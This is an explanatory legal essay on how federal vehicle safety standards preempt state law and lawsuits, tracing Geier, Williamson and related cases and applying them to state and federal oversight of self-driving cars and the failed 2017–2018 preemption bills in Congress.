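# Federal Preemption in Vehicle Safety: Geier, Williamson, Self-Driving Cars and the Precedent for AI

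## When a federal car safety standard blocks a lawsuit: the airbag and seatbelt cases

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law prevail when the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute (express preemption), or a court can infer preemption. The Congressional Research Service's legal primer, *Federal Preemption* (2019), divides the inferred kind into field preemption, where federal regulation is so pervasive or the federal interest so dominant that it leaves states no room to regulate, and conflict preemption. A conflict exists when it is impossible to obey both laws (impossibility preemption) or when a state law would frustrate a federal purpose (obstacle preemption). Much depends on whether a federal rule is a floor, meaning a minimum that states and juries may exceed,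 or a ceiling, which they may not. The primer's 2023 edition (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes) lists conflict with a federal ceiling among the obstacles the Supreme Court has recognized.

The main federal statute on car safety is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation (DOT), issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) under it. Manufacturers certify their own compliance and don't need government approval before selling a car. NHTSA tests cars afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic law and regulate insurance. State courts also hear common-law (tort) suits, which seek damages under rules made by judges, for example by alleging that a car's design was defective.

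Two clauses of the Safety Act, both now in 49 U.S.C. 30103, bear on whether a federal standard blocks a lawsuit. While a federal standard is in effect, subsection (b) allows a state standard on the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. Subsection (e), the saving clause, provides that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law." The clauses are in tension because a jury that finds a car defective for lacking an airbag has, in effect, held the maker to a stricter standard than the federal one.

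### The missing airbag: Geier v. American Honda

In January 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. She was wearing her lap and shoulder belts but was still seriously injured. Geier and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia tort law, claiming that the car was negligently and defectively designed because it had no driver's airbag. FMVSS 208, the federal standard on protecting occupants in a crash, required passive restraints (devices such as airbags or automatic seatbelts, which work without the occupant doing anything) in only 10% of a maker's 1987 cars, and Honda had complied with federal law by installing them in other cars. Courts in New York, Ohio, Arizona, Indiana and New Hampshire had let "no airbag" suits go ahead, but every federal appeals court to consider such suits had blocked them.

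The U.S. Supreme Court's *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2000) settled the split in the manufacturers' favor, 5 to 4. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, began with the express preemption clause, and on that point Honda lost. Honda argued that a verdict for Geier would amount to a "safety standard" not identical to the federal one. The argument had some support, because a majority of the justices had already read the word "requirement" in a similar statute as one that could cover duties under tort law. Breyer replied that the saving clause presupposes a significant number of tort suits to save, and almost none would remain if the express clause barred every suit that asked for more than the federal standard. He therefore read the express clause as covering only state statutes and regulations. The federal government, which was not a party but filed a brief on Honda's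 side, agreed. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance* (1999) pointed out that the Act uses the same words, "establish" and "standard," for what the Secretary of Transportation does. Those words fit a legislature or an agency better than a jury deciding one case.

Geier's lawyers argued that the saving clause went further and preserved every tort suit, even one that conflicted with federal policy. Breyer held that the clause only stops manufacturers from arguing that compliance with a federal standard automatically shields them from liability, and that ordinary conflict preemption still applies. He gave the example of FMVSS 212, which requires windshields to stay in place in a crash so that occupants are not thrown from the car. Without conflict preemption, a jury could hold a manufacturer liable because a windshield stayed in place,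 and the manufacturer would pay damages for obeying federal law. Breyer saw no sign that Congress had meant the saving clause to eliminate conflict preemption. He accepted that Congress could write a statute that tolerates such conflicts, and later bills to rewrite the saving clause would rely on that power.

The remaining question was whether the suit conflicted with FMVSS 208, and the answer depended on why DOT had not simply required airbags. By 1984 the department had spent some fifteen years trying to protect people who would not buckle up. It required manual belts in 1967, found that most occupants ignored them, and began adding passive restraints to the standard in 1970. For some model years it let carmakers instead install an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the occupants fastened their belts. The public hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress forbade DOT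 to require it or even accept it as compliance. One Secretary of Transportation then suspended the passive-restraint rule, and his successor restored it. In 1981 a new administration's Secretary rescinded it, mainly because carmakers planned to meet it almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach. The Supreme Court held the rescission unlawful, and in 1984 a later Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued the version that governed Geier's car.

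Dole considered an all-airbag rule and rejected it. DOT estimated that only 12.5% of front-seat passengers wore their manual belts, so automatic protection had obvious value. But an airbag alone protected people less well than a buckled lap and shoulder belt. Airbags would also add about $320 to the price of a car, and owners might not pay $800 to replace one after a crash. Airbags could injure people sitting out of position, usually children in small cars. Breyer noted that the government had confirmed 158 deaths from airbags by April 2000. Above all, DOT feared another backlash like the one against the interlock. A mix of devices would give buyers a choice, produce data on which device worked better, and give the industry time to cut costs or invent something superior. DOT therefore phased in the requirement for automatic protection, starting with 10% of each maker's new cars for 1987,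 rising to 25% and then 40%, and covering every new car after September 1, 1989. The requirement would have lapsed if two-thirds of the states had passed suitable laws requiring people to wear seatbelts.

Breyer concluded that a verdict for Geier would have been an obstacle to this plan, so federal law preempted the suit. A tort duty to install airbags would have applied to every similar 1987 car connected with the District of Columbia, even though DOT required a passive restraint of any kind in only 10% of cars nationwide. It would have replaced the mix of devices with a single device and the gradual phase-in with an immediate requirement. It might also have made states less likely to pass laws requiring seatbelt use.

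Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justices Souter, Thomas and Ginsburg, agreed that the express clause did not reach tort suits but disagreed with nearly everything else in the majority opinion. The Safety Act defines a safety standard as a "minimum standard," and Stevens read FMVSS 208 as setting only minimums. Dole had put no cap on airbags and had even given makers extra credit for them, counting each airbag car as one and a half cars toward the quota. Stevens likened the standard to the British lifeboat regulations with which the *Titanic* had complied. Breyer replied that DOT had no reason to cap airbags when the likely danger was that makers would install too few or none. That explains the missing cap, but if DOT worried about too few airbags, suits that pushed makers to install more would have helped, at least until the public rebelled. The majority's case for a ceiling therefore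 depends heavily on the fear of backlash and the wish for variety.

Stevens also doubted that lawsuits would have disturbed the plan. Before 1984 the risk of liability had not led any maker to install airbags in a substantial portion of its cars. A suit takes years to reach a verdict and a redesign takes longer, so the phase-in would have ended before any verdict could upset it. And a maker that lost a suit over a car with no passive restraint would not have had to choose an airbag as the fix. Breyer rejected this approach. He wrote that preemption cases ordinarily assume people will comply with the state-law duty in question, and he thought some of Stevens's predictions were speculative.

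Stevens and Breyer disagreed most deeply about who may decide to displace state law, and how. Stevens argued that courts should presume state law survives in areas states have traditionally governed, unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. He thought this presumption mattered even more with agencies, because they do not represent the states. In his view, an agency that wants to preempt state law should propose to do so in a public rulemaking, where states can object. FMVSS 208 did not mention preemption, and DOT's position came from court briefs filed years after the rule. Breyer answered that conflict preemption depends on whether a conflict exists, not on whether the agency announced one. He reasoned that requiring a formal announcement would allow some conflicts that neither the agency nor Congress could have wanted.

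The *Geier* ruling itself was narrow. Stevens sardonically restated it as a regulation the Secretary might have written. His version did not apply to cars built before September 1986 or to cars built once DOT required airbags in all new cars, as it did from the 1998 model year. It also allowed a claim that a particular model's peculiarities called for one type of restraint rather than another, a possibility Breyer also left open.

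### The missing shoulder belt: Williamson v. Mazda

Lower courts soon read the decision more broadly. Federal and state judges concluded that where FMVSS 208 let makers choose between two kinds of rear seatbelt, no jury could penalize them for choosing the cheaper kind. The case that corrected this reading began with a collision in August 2002. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* recounts that Delbert Williamson was driving his family's 1993 Mazda minivan. His daughter Alexa sat behind him, and his wife Thanh sat beside Alexa, next to the aisle. Delbert and Alexa had lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. Thanh had only a lap belt, and the family alleged that her body "jackknifed" around it, causing the abdominal injuries that killed her.

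The 1989 version of FMVSS 208 required lap-and-shoulder belts in rear seats next to the doors but let manufacturers install either these or lap-only belts in middle and aisle seats. California's courts relied on *Geier* to dismiss the Williamson family's claim. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to revive it, with Justice Kagan taking no part. Justice Breyer again wrote the majority opinion. The statute was the same, so his earlier readings of the express preemption clause and the saving clause still held, and the only open question was whether the lawsuit actually conflicted with the regulation. A verdict for the Williamsons would restrict Mazda's choice of belt, just as a verdict for Geier would have restricted Honda's choice of restraint. But Breyer explained that preserving the manufacturer's choice had been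 a "significant objective" of the regulation in *Geier* and was not one in *Williamson*.

He reached that conclusion by examining DOT's reasons one at a time. In 1984 the department had declined to require shoulder belts in rear seats, partly because they might interfere with child seats that used a tether. By 1989 changes in child seat design had eased that concern. DOT now expected people who wore shoulder belts in front to wear them in the back too, was convinced that they were safer than lap belts, and was not trying to encourage a mix of belts or the development of alternatives. It noted that a belt stretched across an aisle might hinder passengers getting in and out of the row behind, but it encouraged manufacturers to solve the problem and install the belts anyway. DOT did not require shoulder belts in inner seats mainly because they cost significantly more to install there than beside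 a door, and it judged that a mandate would not be cost-effective.

Breyer did not think that judgment about cost made the standard a ceiling on what state law could require. Many federal safety rules, perhaps most, stop where the agency thinks a further requirement would cost too much. If that were enough to block stricter state-law duties, nearly every federal standard would become a maximum, and the saving clause would have little left to protect. DOT had also expected costs to fall, because manufacturers were already installing the belts voluntarily. Breyer allowed that the agency could decide to preempt state law on grounds of cost-effectiveness, but the record would have to show that it had done so, and this one did not.

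The cases came out differently because of DOT's reasoning when it wrote each rule. The fact that shoulder belts turned out to be a good idea doesn't explain the difference, because airbags did too. DOT eventually made both compulsory, requiring lap-and-shoulder belts in all forward-facing rear seats of passenger cars and lighter multipurpose vehicles built from September 2007.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the opinion and wrote separately to reject the broad reading of *Geier*. In her view, agencies often give manufacturers options, and an option alone does not establish preemption. A court should find preemption only if the manufacturer shows evidence that the agency needed manufacturers to have the choice in order to achieve a regulatory goal. Her formulation is probably more useful to a trial judge than the Court's, because she specifies what a manufacturer must prove.

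Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but rejected the majority's method. He would have decided the case on the saving clause alone, which says that complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Mazda's compliance therefore did not block the suit. He regarded obstacle preemption as unconstitutional because it gives legal force to purposes that nobody enacted. He complained that the majority had identified no difference between the airbag choice and the seatbelt choice on the face of FMVSS 208, and had distinguished them only through "psychoanalysis" of the regulators, asking whether they had wanted manufacturers to choose or had merely let them. That is hard to fault as a description. A manufacturer or an injured passenger cannot tell from the text of a standard alone whether it is a floor or a ceiling. They have to read the agency's explanation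 in the Federal Register, sometimes decades old, and guess how a court will weigh it.

The government's position in court also matters. In *Geier* the majority placed "some weight" on DOT's view that airbag suits would frustrate its plan, because the subject was technical, Congress had put DOT in charge of it, and the department had taken the same position in earlier cases. In *Williamson* the government backed the injured family, and Breyer repeated that the agency's views "should make a difference." The side the government supported won both times, but the government had not changed its theory between the cases. The Department of Justice had argued in 1999 that a standard with several options does not block a suit unless DOT found the options necessary for safety. Its example was FMVSS 125, which allows several designs for the reflective devices that warn traffic of a stopped vehicle. It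 remains uncertain how much the government's support matters on its own. Breyer wrote in *Geier* that the answer was clear enough without giving DOT's view special weight, and the government's position did not conflict with the rulemaking record in either case.

### The test, and the stricter rule for state legislation

For a tort suit, then, the test runs as follows. Take the duty that the plaintiff wants enforced and assume that manufacturers obey it. If they would have to break a federal standard to do so, federal law blocks the suit. If they would only lose an option that the standard left them, the suit goes ahead unless preserving that option was a significant regulatory objective. To find out, a court examines the history of the standard, the agency's explanation at the time and the government's current view. Applied to the Court's own examples, the test gives these results:

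| Alleged defect | What the federal standard requires | Why the suit does or does not conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antilock brakes | FMVSS 105 sets minimum brake performance | DOT never found that requiring antilock brakes would harm safety | Floor: suit proceeds |
| Windshield stays in place in a crash | FMVSS 212 requires it to stay in place | A maker could not obey both duties | Direct conflict: suit blocked |
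| No airbag in a 1987 car | FMVSS 208 (1984 version) requires some passive restraint in 10% of cars | DOT wanted a mix of devices and a gradual start | Ceiling: suit blocked |
| Lap belt only in a rear inner seat | FMVSS 208 (1989 version) allows a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt | DOT left the choice open mainly because of cost | Floor: suit proceeds |

A suit that is not preempted may still fail. The plaintiff has to prove the design was defective, and as Stevens observed in his *Geier* dissent, a manufacturer can offer its compliance with the federal standard as evidence against a defect.

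Courts make no such inquiry into federal purposes when a state legislature or regulator sets a standard. Under section 30103(b) of the U.S. Code, a state standard that covers the same aspect of performance as a federal one is preempted unless the two are identical, even if the state standard would improve safety and DOT would not object to it. California could not have passed a law in 1993 requiring shoulder belts in the aisle seats of new minivans, although a California jury could later hold Mazda liable for leaving one out. The Department of Justice conceded in 1999 that this difference creates some tension within the Act, and attributed it to a compromise in Congress between uniform rules for manufacturers and compensation for people hurt in crashes.

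Under two small exceptions to the express preemption clause, states may enforce standards identical to the federal ones and may require higher performance from vehicles they obtain for their own use. More importantly, the clause applies only while a federal standard is in effect for the same aspect of performance, and no federal standard covers the driving that software does in a self-driving car.

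## Who regulates self-driving cars while no federal standard covers the driving

For conventional cars, the division is old and fairly clear. NHTSA regulates the vehicle, and states regulate the driver and the roads. State officials broadly accept this split. *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, an article in the AASHTO Journal, which is published by the association of state highway and transportation officials, describes the design, construction and performance of vehicles as a "federal obligation" and calls for state and local governments to remain the "primary authorities" on the rules of the road.

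An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, so it falls under both state authority over driving and federal authority over vehicle safety. If a human driver steers past traffic cones into a closed lane, the state can fine the driver or suspend the license, and nobody blames the carmaker. If an ADS does the same thing, the error comes from a product that a company designed and installed across its fleet, so the state can treat it as bad driving and NHTSA can treat it as a defect. The lawyer Kara Fischer (2026) reports in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that DOT regards a traffic violation by an automated vehicle as possible evidence of a safety defect and calls the federal and state roles "increasingly complementary."

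### Two state regimes

Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must show its competence in stages, testing with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The DMV also decides where the cars may go. In November 2025 it let Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, expand from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

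The April rules also let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations and require the company to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports. Officials can electronically order a company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes. A company whose cars don't comply could lose some or all of its permit, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

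Texas requires much less than California. Under Senate Bill 2205, passed in 2017, a car could run with nobody aboard if it was capable of obeying traffic law, met federal vehicle standards, carried a recording device, and was registered and insured. The law made the owner of the driving system the "operator" for traffic-law purposes and barred cities from adding their own rules. No state agency had to approve the car's driving first. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, added a state authorization requirement for commercial driverless service, which took effect in 2026. Applicants still largely certify their own compliance, by filing a plan for first responders and a statement that their vehicles meet the statutory conditions. The Texas DMV can suspend or restrict the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public, but Texas has no equivalent of California's staged test miles.

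Because the state reviews less beforehand, more depends on what happens after a crash, and the federal government has been active at that stage. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating the developer Avride after crashes in Texas. The law firm Covington (2026) quotes the agency as saying that each crash involved the system's competence at changing lanes, responding to other vehicles or responding to objects partly blocking the lane. State examiners look for the same skills in people applying for a license.

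### What federal silence preempts

The Safety Act's express preemption clause doesn't apply to either regime, because no federal standard covers the driving. NHTSA pointed out this gap in June 2026, when it proposed changes to FMVSS 135, the brake standard for light vehicles. That standard covers how well the brakes stop the car. NHTSA called it "an independent question" whether the system applies them at the right moment, as quoted by Covington. The clause therefore doesn't cover California's requirements about driving, even if they amount to requirements about vehicle performance.

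A manufacturer can still argue that the absence of a standard reflects a federal policy, and that a state rule or verdict would obstruct that policy. The Supreme Court first dealt with this argument under the Safety Act in *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995). Two tractor-trailers without antilock brakes had jackknifed in separate accidents in Georgia, and the victims sued over the missing brakes. NHTSA had once issued a standard on truck stopping distances that in practice required antilock brakes, but a federal appeals court suspended it in 1978 and the agency had not replaced it. The Supreme Court let the suits proceed. A truck maker could install antilock brakes without breaking any federal rule, and a verdict could not frustrate a federal purpose regarding antilock brakes because the government had none. But the standard was missing because of a court order, and the justices noted that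 agency officials had not decided to leave truck brakes unregulated. An agency that did decide against regulating might therefore have a stronger claim to preempt.

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not block a state-law suit over a missing guard. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat and died when the propeller struck her, and her husband sued the engine's manufacturer for selling it without a guard. The Coast Guard, which regulates boat safety under a separate statute, had studied propeller guards and decided in 1990 not to require them, because the accident data were too thin to justify a rule and it knew of no guard that suited all boats. The Court found that these reasons explained why the Coast Guard had not imposed a national requirement, but did not show that it had decided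 to bar states from imposing their own.

The closest precedent for driving software comes from a state court. In 2015 a 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokee hit Melissa Varela's stopped car and killed her child. Chrysler offered automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes, but this Jeep did not have it. Varela sued, alleging that the system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe. NHTSA had no standard on the technology at the time. It had used guidance and its New Car Assessment Program, which rates new cars for buyers, to encourage automakers to adopt the technology, and in 2017 it had denied a petition to make it mandatory. According to Midpage, a legal research service, Chrysler argued that these steps amounted to a federal policy of voluntary adoption and manufacturer choice, which a verdict for Varela would frustrate.

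An Arizona appeals court accepted that kind of argument in *Dashi v. Nissan* (2019), but the Arizona Supreme Court rejected it and overruled *Dashi* in *Varela v. FCA US LLC* (2022). The justices reviewed the rating program, several years of guidance, the 2017 denial and notices of proposed rulemaking from 2020, and found no authoritative federal policy that conflicted with the suit. According to Midpage, they read *Geier* as controlling only when there is a specific regulation that the agency explained at the time.

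### The argument from design variety

Chrysler's argument applies easily to self-driving cars. Suppose a passenger claims that a robotaxi was defective because it relied on cameras and had no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The company's lawyers could answer that NHTSA has deliberately left the choice of sensors open for a decade so that companies can prove competing designs. A verdict for the passenger would push every company toward lidar, much as a verdict for Alexis Geier would have pushed every carmaker toward airbags. The lawyers could also quote NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), in which the agency asked for comments on how to judge these systems and wanted to ensure "the needed flexibility to enable further innovation."

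Under *Williamson* that is not enough. The company would have to show that preserving the choice was a significant objective of a federal regulation, and so far the choice exists because NHTSA hasn't regulated. The 2020 document was a request for comments. NHTSA's later conduct doesn't help the company much, because the agency is working on a driving standard and so has plainly not decided that there should be none. Its position looks more like the Coast Guard's when it was waiting for better data than like Secretary Dole's when she chose a mix of airbags and automatic belts. *Varela* supports the same conclusion, although it binds only Arizona's courts, and *Dashi* shows that judges can read much the same record differently.

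The argument for preemption is stronger once NHTSA has written a rule and explained it, as it has for automatic emergency braking with FMVSS 127. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major automakers from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). It explained that current systems still struggle at high speed and in low light, and that more time would prevent a premature rollout. A company sued over a 2028 car whose braking fell short of FMVSS 127 could compare that lead time to the gradual phase-in that mattered in *Geier*. The comparison would help little if the company had left the feature out altogether, as Chrysler did in Varela's case, because NHTSA says almost all new light vehicles already have it.

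### What NHTSA has done without a standard

NHTSA has worked mainly with powers it already had. It issued voluntary guidance on automated driving in 2017, supplemented it in 2020 and began a new version in 2026. Because the guidance isn't binding, the agency's leverage has come from information and recalls. Since 2021, a standing general order has required companies to report crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) or certain driver-assistance systems. Before that, the agency learned of such crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them. After narrowing the order in 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged ADS crashes between June and the end of that year. Follow-up under the narrowed order contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim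 Guidance* (2026). The number of crashes doesn't measure how safe the cars are without the miles driven, but the agency now hears about incidents it would once have missed.

Recalls can reach driving behavior because a car can have a safety defect without violating any standard. In July 2026, NHTSA threatened enforcement in a letter to developers about driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and cones. Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency" but that its letter named no company and defined no level of performance. Developers had to work out for themselves what would satisfy the agency.

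NHTSA has gone furthest in regulating operations through exemptions. A robotaxi built without a steering wheel or pedals can't meet every standard written for a human driver, so its maker needs an exemption to sell it or charge for rides. On July 30, 2026, the agency granted one to Zoox, a robotaxi developer, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). Under its new approach, NHTSA attaches an "operational authorization" to such an exemption and can revise it as the technology changes. A company might begin with a small, low-speed service in one area and ask for more later. This is close to how California uses its permits, but NHTSA's approach applies only to vehicles that need an exemption.

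In the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA also proposed a broader form of oversight, the *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (AV STEP), a voluntary national program for evaluating and overseeing vehicles with an ADS. It withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. According to Covington, the agency cited industry comments suggesting that few companies would join, and safety advocates' concern that a voluntary program would not be comprehensive enough. That explanation offers little support to a defendant arguing that federal policy favors a variety of designs.

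Most of the formal proposals of 2026 concern equipment. NHTSA would excuse vehicles with no manual controls from displaying the gear position and from the rules on wipers and defrosters. It would also let them omit the brake pedal as long as they still stopped within the same distance. If NHTSA finalizes these changes, designs like Zoox's may no longer need exemptions. The brake change could also give manufacturers a plausible preemption argument, because a claim that a robotaxi was defective for lacking a brake pedal would challenge a design that NHTSA had considered and chosen to allow. The argument would still have to pass the test in *Williamson*.

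### Waymo and the California freeways

Waymo's driving in construction zones came under both state and federal oversight in 2026. The company paused its freeway rides in May and in June filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that freeway service resumed later in the year. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another moved to get around California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

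On November 11 the California DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order bars driverless operation on every freeway in the state until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. A DMV spokesperson told the Associated Press that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of repeated incursions, and mentioned similar incidents on May 18 (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the US 101 encounters caused no injuries or collisions. It kept operating on city streets but also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which the DMV had no power to order.

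The June recall and the November order concerned the same behavior but rested on different powers. Waymo made the recall under the Safety Act, which requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect to NHTSA and remedy it wherever the vehicles are. The DMV's order applied to Waymo's permission to operate in California, and the department issued it partly because earlier fixes had not stopped the incursions. According to Potter, the department wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and it has given no timeline for its review.

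Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a better overall record than this episode suggests. But that average doesn't measure the risk to road workers standing in closed lanes, which was the DMV's concern. The episode is decent evidence for keeping a second regulator, because the problem came back after a recall had addressed it, and the state could take the cars off the freeway within a week.

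### The promised competency standard

NHTSA intends to set a standard for the driving itself. It announced the start of that work in March 2026 and expects it to produce one or more new FMVSS. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that NHTSA would identify "behavioral competencies," with tests to measure them. He said officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends. In a national strategy released on September 3, the US Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency."

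The strategy is not binding, and by early December no proposed competency standard had followed it. In September the agency was still drafting an advance notice, a request for comments that comes before a proposal, and it had planned to publish that notice in October. That month it did propose a change to the lighting standard, which *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes as a set of equipment specifications for automated vehicles. There is reason to doubt the timetable, since the 2020 request for comments was also an advance notice and led to no standard. The research consortium that NHTSA is funding to gather data for the new standard also has a three-year budget, which would carry it past the end of the president's term in January 2029.

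The Safety Act also limits what the agency can write. A standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with tests that let a manufacturer know whether its vehicle passes. In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations regulation under which manufacturers provide a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. That regulation has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through rulemaking. Judging whether a safety case is convincing is hard to reconcile with an objective pass-or-fail test, so the first American standard will probably test particular maneuvers.

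The choice of tests would determine how much state law the standard displaces. An advance notice or a proposal displaces none. If NHTSA put into effect a standard on detecting closed lanes, California could no longer impose a different work-zone test, even a stricter one, though it could still ticket Waymo for driving into a closure. An order like the one of November 11 would be harder to classify. The DMV would call it a decision about who may use the freeway. Waymo could reply that requiring proof that its system reliably detects construction zones amounts to setting a performance standard. Courts have not had to choose between those positions, because there has been no federal standard to compare with the state's demand.

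Injured people could still sue under the saving clause, subject to the test in *Geier* and *Williamson*. Much would depend on whether NHTSA explained its tests as a minimum or as part of a deliberate plan, such as a gradual introduction. The agency has said it wants a single national standard to end the "patchwork" of state rules, but the September strategy does not change the existing division of authority. DOT has not waited for its own rulemaking. In a July 2026 letter that Fischer quotes, Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws."

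## Bills in Congress to override state rules on cars, 2017 to 2026

Congress had already considered what Duffy was asking for. In 2017 the House and Senate each took up a bill to stop states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving cars, although NHTSA had no standard on automated driving to replace the state rules. Both bills failed in 2018, and later attempts have met much the same objections.

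### Preemption without a standard

The House bill was the *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017), or SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388). It would have barred any state law "regarding the design, construction, or performance" of a highly automated vehicle unless the law was identical to a federal standard. For self-driving cars, the bill dropped the existing clause's condition that a federal standard be in effect, so states could not have regulated these subjects where no federal standard existed.

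States would have kept their laws on registration, licensing, insurance, traffic, inspections and law enforcement, unless a law amounted to an "unreasonable restriction" on design, construction or performance. Courts would have had to decide whether a permit system like California's was a form of licensing or an unreasonable restriction.

The Senate's AV START Act (S. 1885) was somewhat narrower. It covered only vehicles of 10,000 pounds or less, which left out heavy trucks. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Comparative Print of Text of S. 1885, AV START Act* (2018) shows that the bill would have barred state rules on design, construction and performance only in the subject areas of a "safety evaluation report" that manufacturers would have to file. Eno's *Section-by-Section Comparison of House and Senate Autonomous Vehicle Bills* (2017) lists nine areas, among them cybersecurity, crashworthiness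 and how the vehicle accounts for applicable laws. The bar would have ended in each area once a federal standard took effect, but states would not have regained authority there because the existing express preemption clause would then have applied.

Both bills would have required manufacturers to send NHTSA safety documents, but barred the Secretary of Transportation from delaying testing or deployment until the agency had reviewed them, so neither would have replaced state review with federal review. They would also have allowed many more cars on the road that didn't meet every existing standard. The exemption that Zoox later received allows 2,500 vehicles a year. The House bill would have allowed each manufacturer 25,000 in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third and fourth. The Senate committee settled on 15,000, then 40,000, then 80,000, and a manufacturer could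 ask for more after four years.

Both bills protected lawsuits more than they protected state regulation. The House bill repeated the saving clause and added that nothing in the section "shall be construed to preempt common law claims." This probably would not have overturned *Geier*, because the conflict in that case came from FMVSS 208, not from the section of the Safety Act that the bill would have amended. A manufacturer could still have argued that a suit obstructed a particular standard. AV START also kept the saving clause, but the committee's version made its protection for suits "subject to" the new preemption clause. A manufacturer could have used those words to argue that a suit over the design of its software was preempted.

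### Why the Senate never voted

The House passed its bill on September 6, 2017, under suspension of the rules. This procedure, used for bills with broad support, requires a two-thirds majority and allows no floor amendments. State officials were uneasy about the bill. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017) records two letters on it from groups representing legislatures, governors, highway departments and motor vehicle agencies.

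AV START seemed to have the same kind of support. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on October 4, 2017. Its Republican chair, John Thune, who had written the bill with the Democrat Gary Peters, then tried to pass it by "hotline," in which party leaders ask all senators whether they object to passing a bill without a recorded vote. According to Eno's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018*, one Republican and several Democrats placed holds, meaning that they would object. The bill's supporters then needed floor time and probably 60 votes to end debate. A few opponents could hold the bill up in the Senate for more than a year, though they could not have stopped it in the House.

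Senators objected most openly on safety grounds. Dianne Feinstein of California said in December 2017 that she did not want "untested autonomous vehicles on the freeways." Reason, a libertarian magazine, notes that AV START would have preempted regulations her state already had, so her safety objection was also an objection to preemption. In March 2018 Feinstein and four other Democrats published a letter opposing the bill over safety, security and the displacement of state and local rules. That month a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The death made senators more cautious, but some had already placed holds on the bill in 2017.

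Trial lawyers also wanted Congress to ban forced arbitration. A company's terms of service can require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, which would keep a robotaxi passenger out of court even if federal law preserved the right to sue. The bills did not address such clauses, as JD Supra's *Congressional Update on AVs* points out. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed the delay on the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' lobby, arguing that it seized on AV START after losing a Supreme Court case on employment arbitration in May 2018. Eno's *New AV START Discussion Draft Addresses Some Stakeholder Concerns* (2018) also puts much of the blame on trial lawyers. But if their demand for a ban dates from May 2018, it came months after senators first placed holds on the bill.

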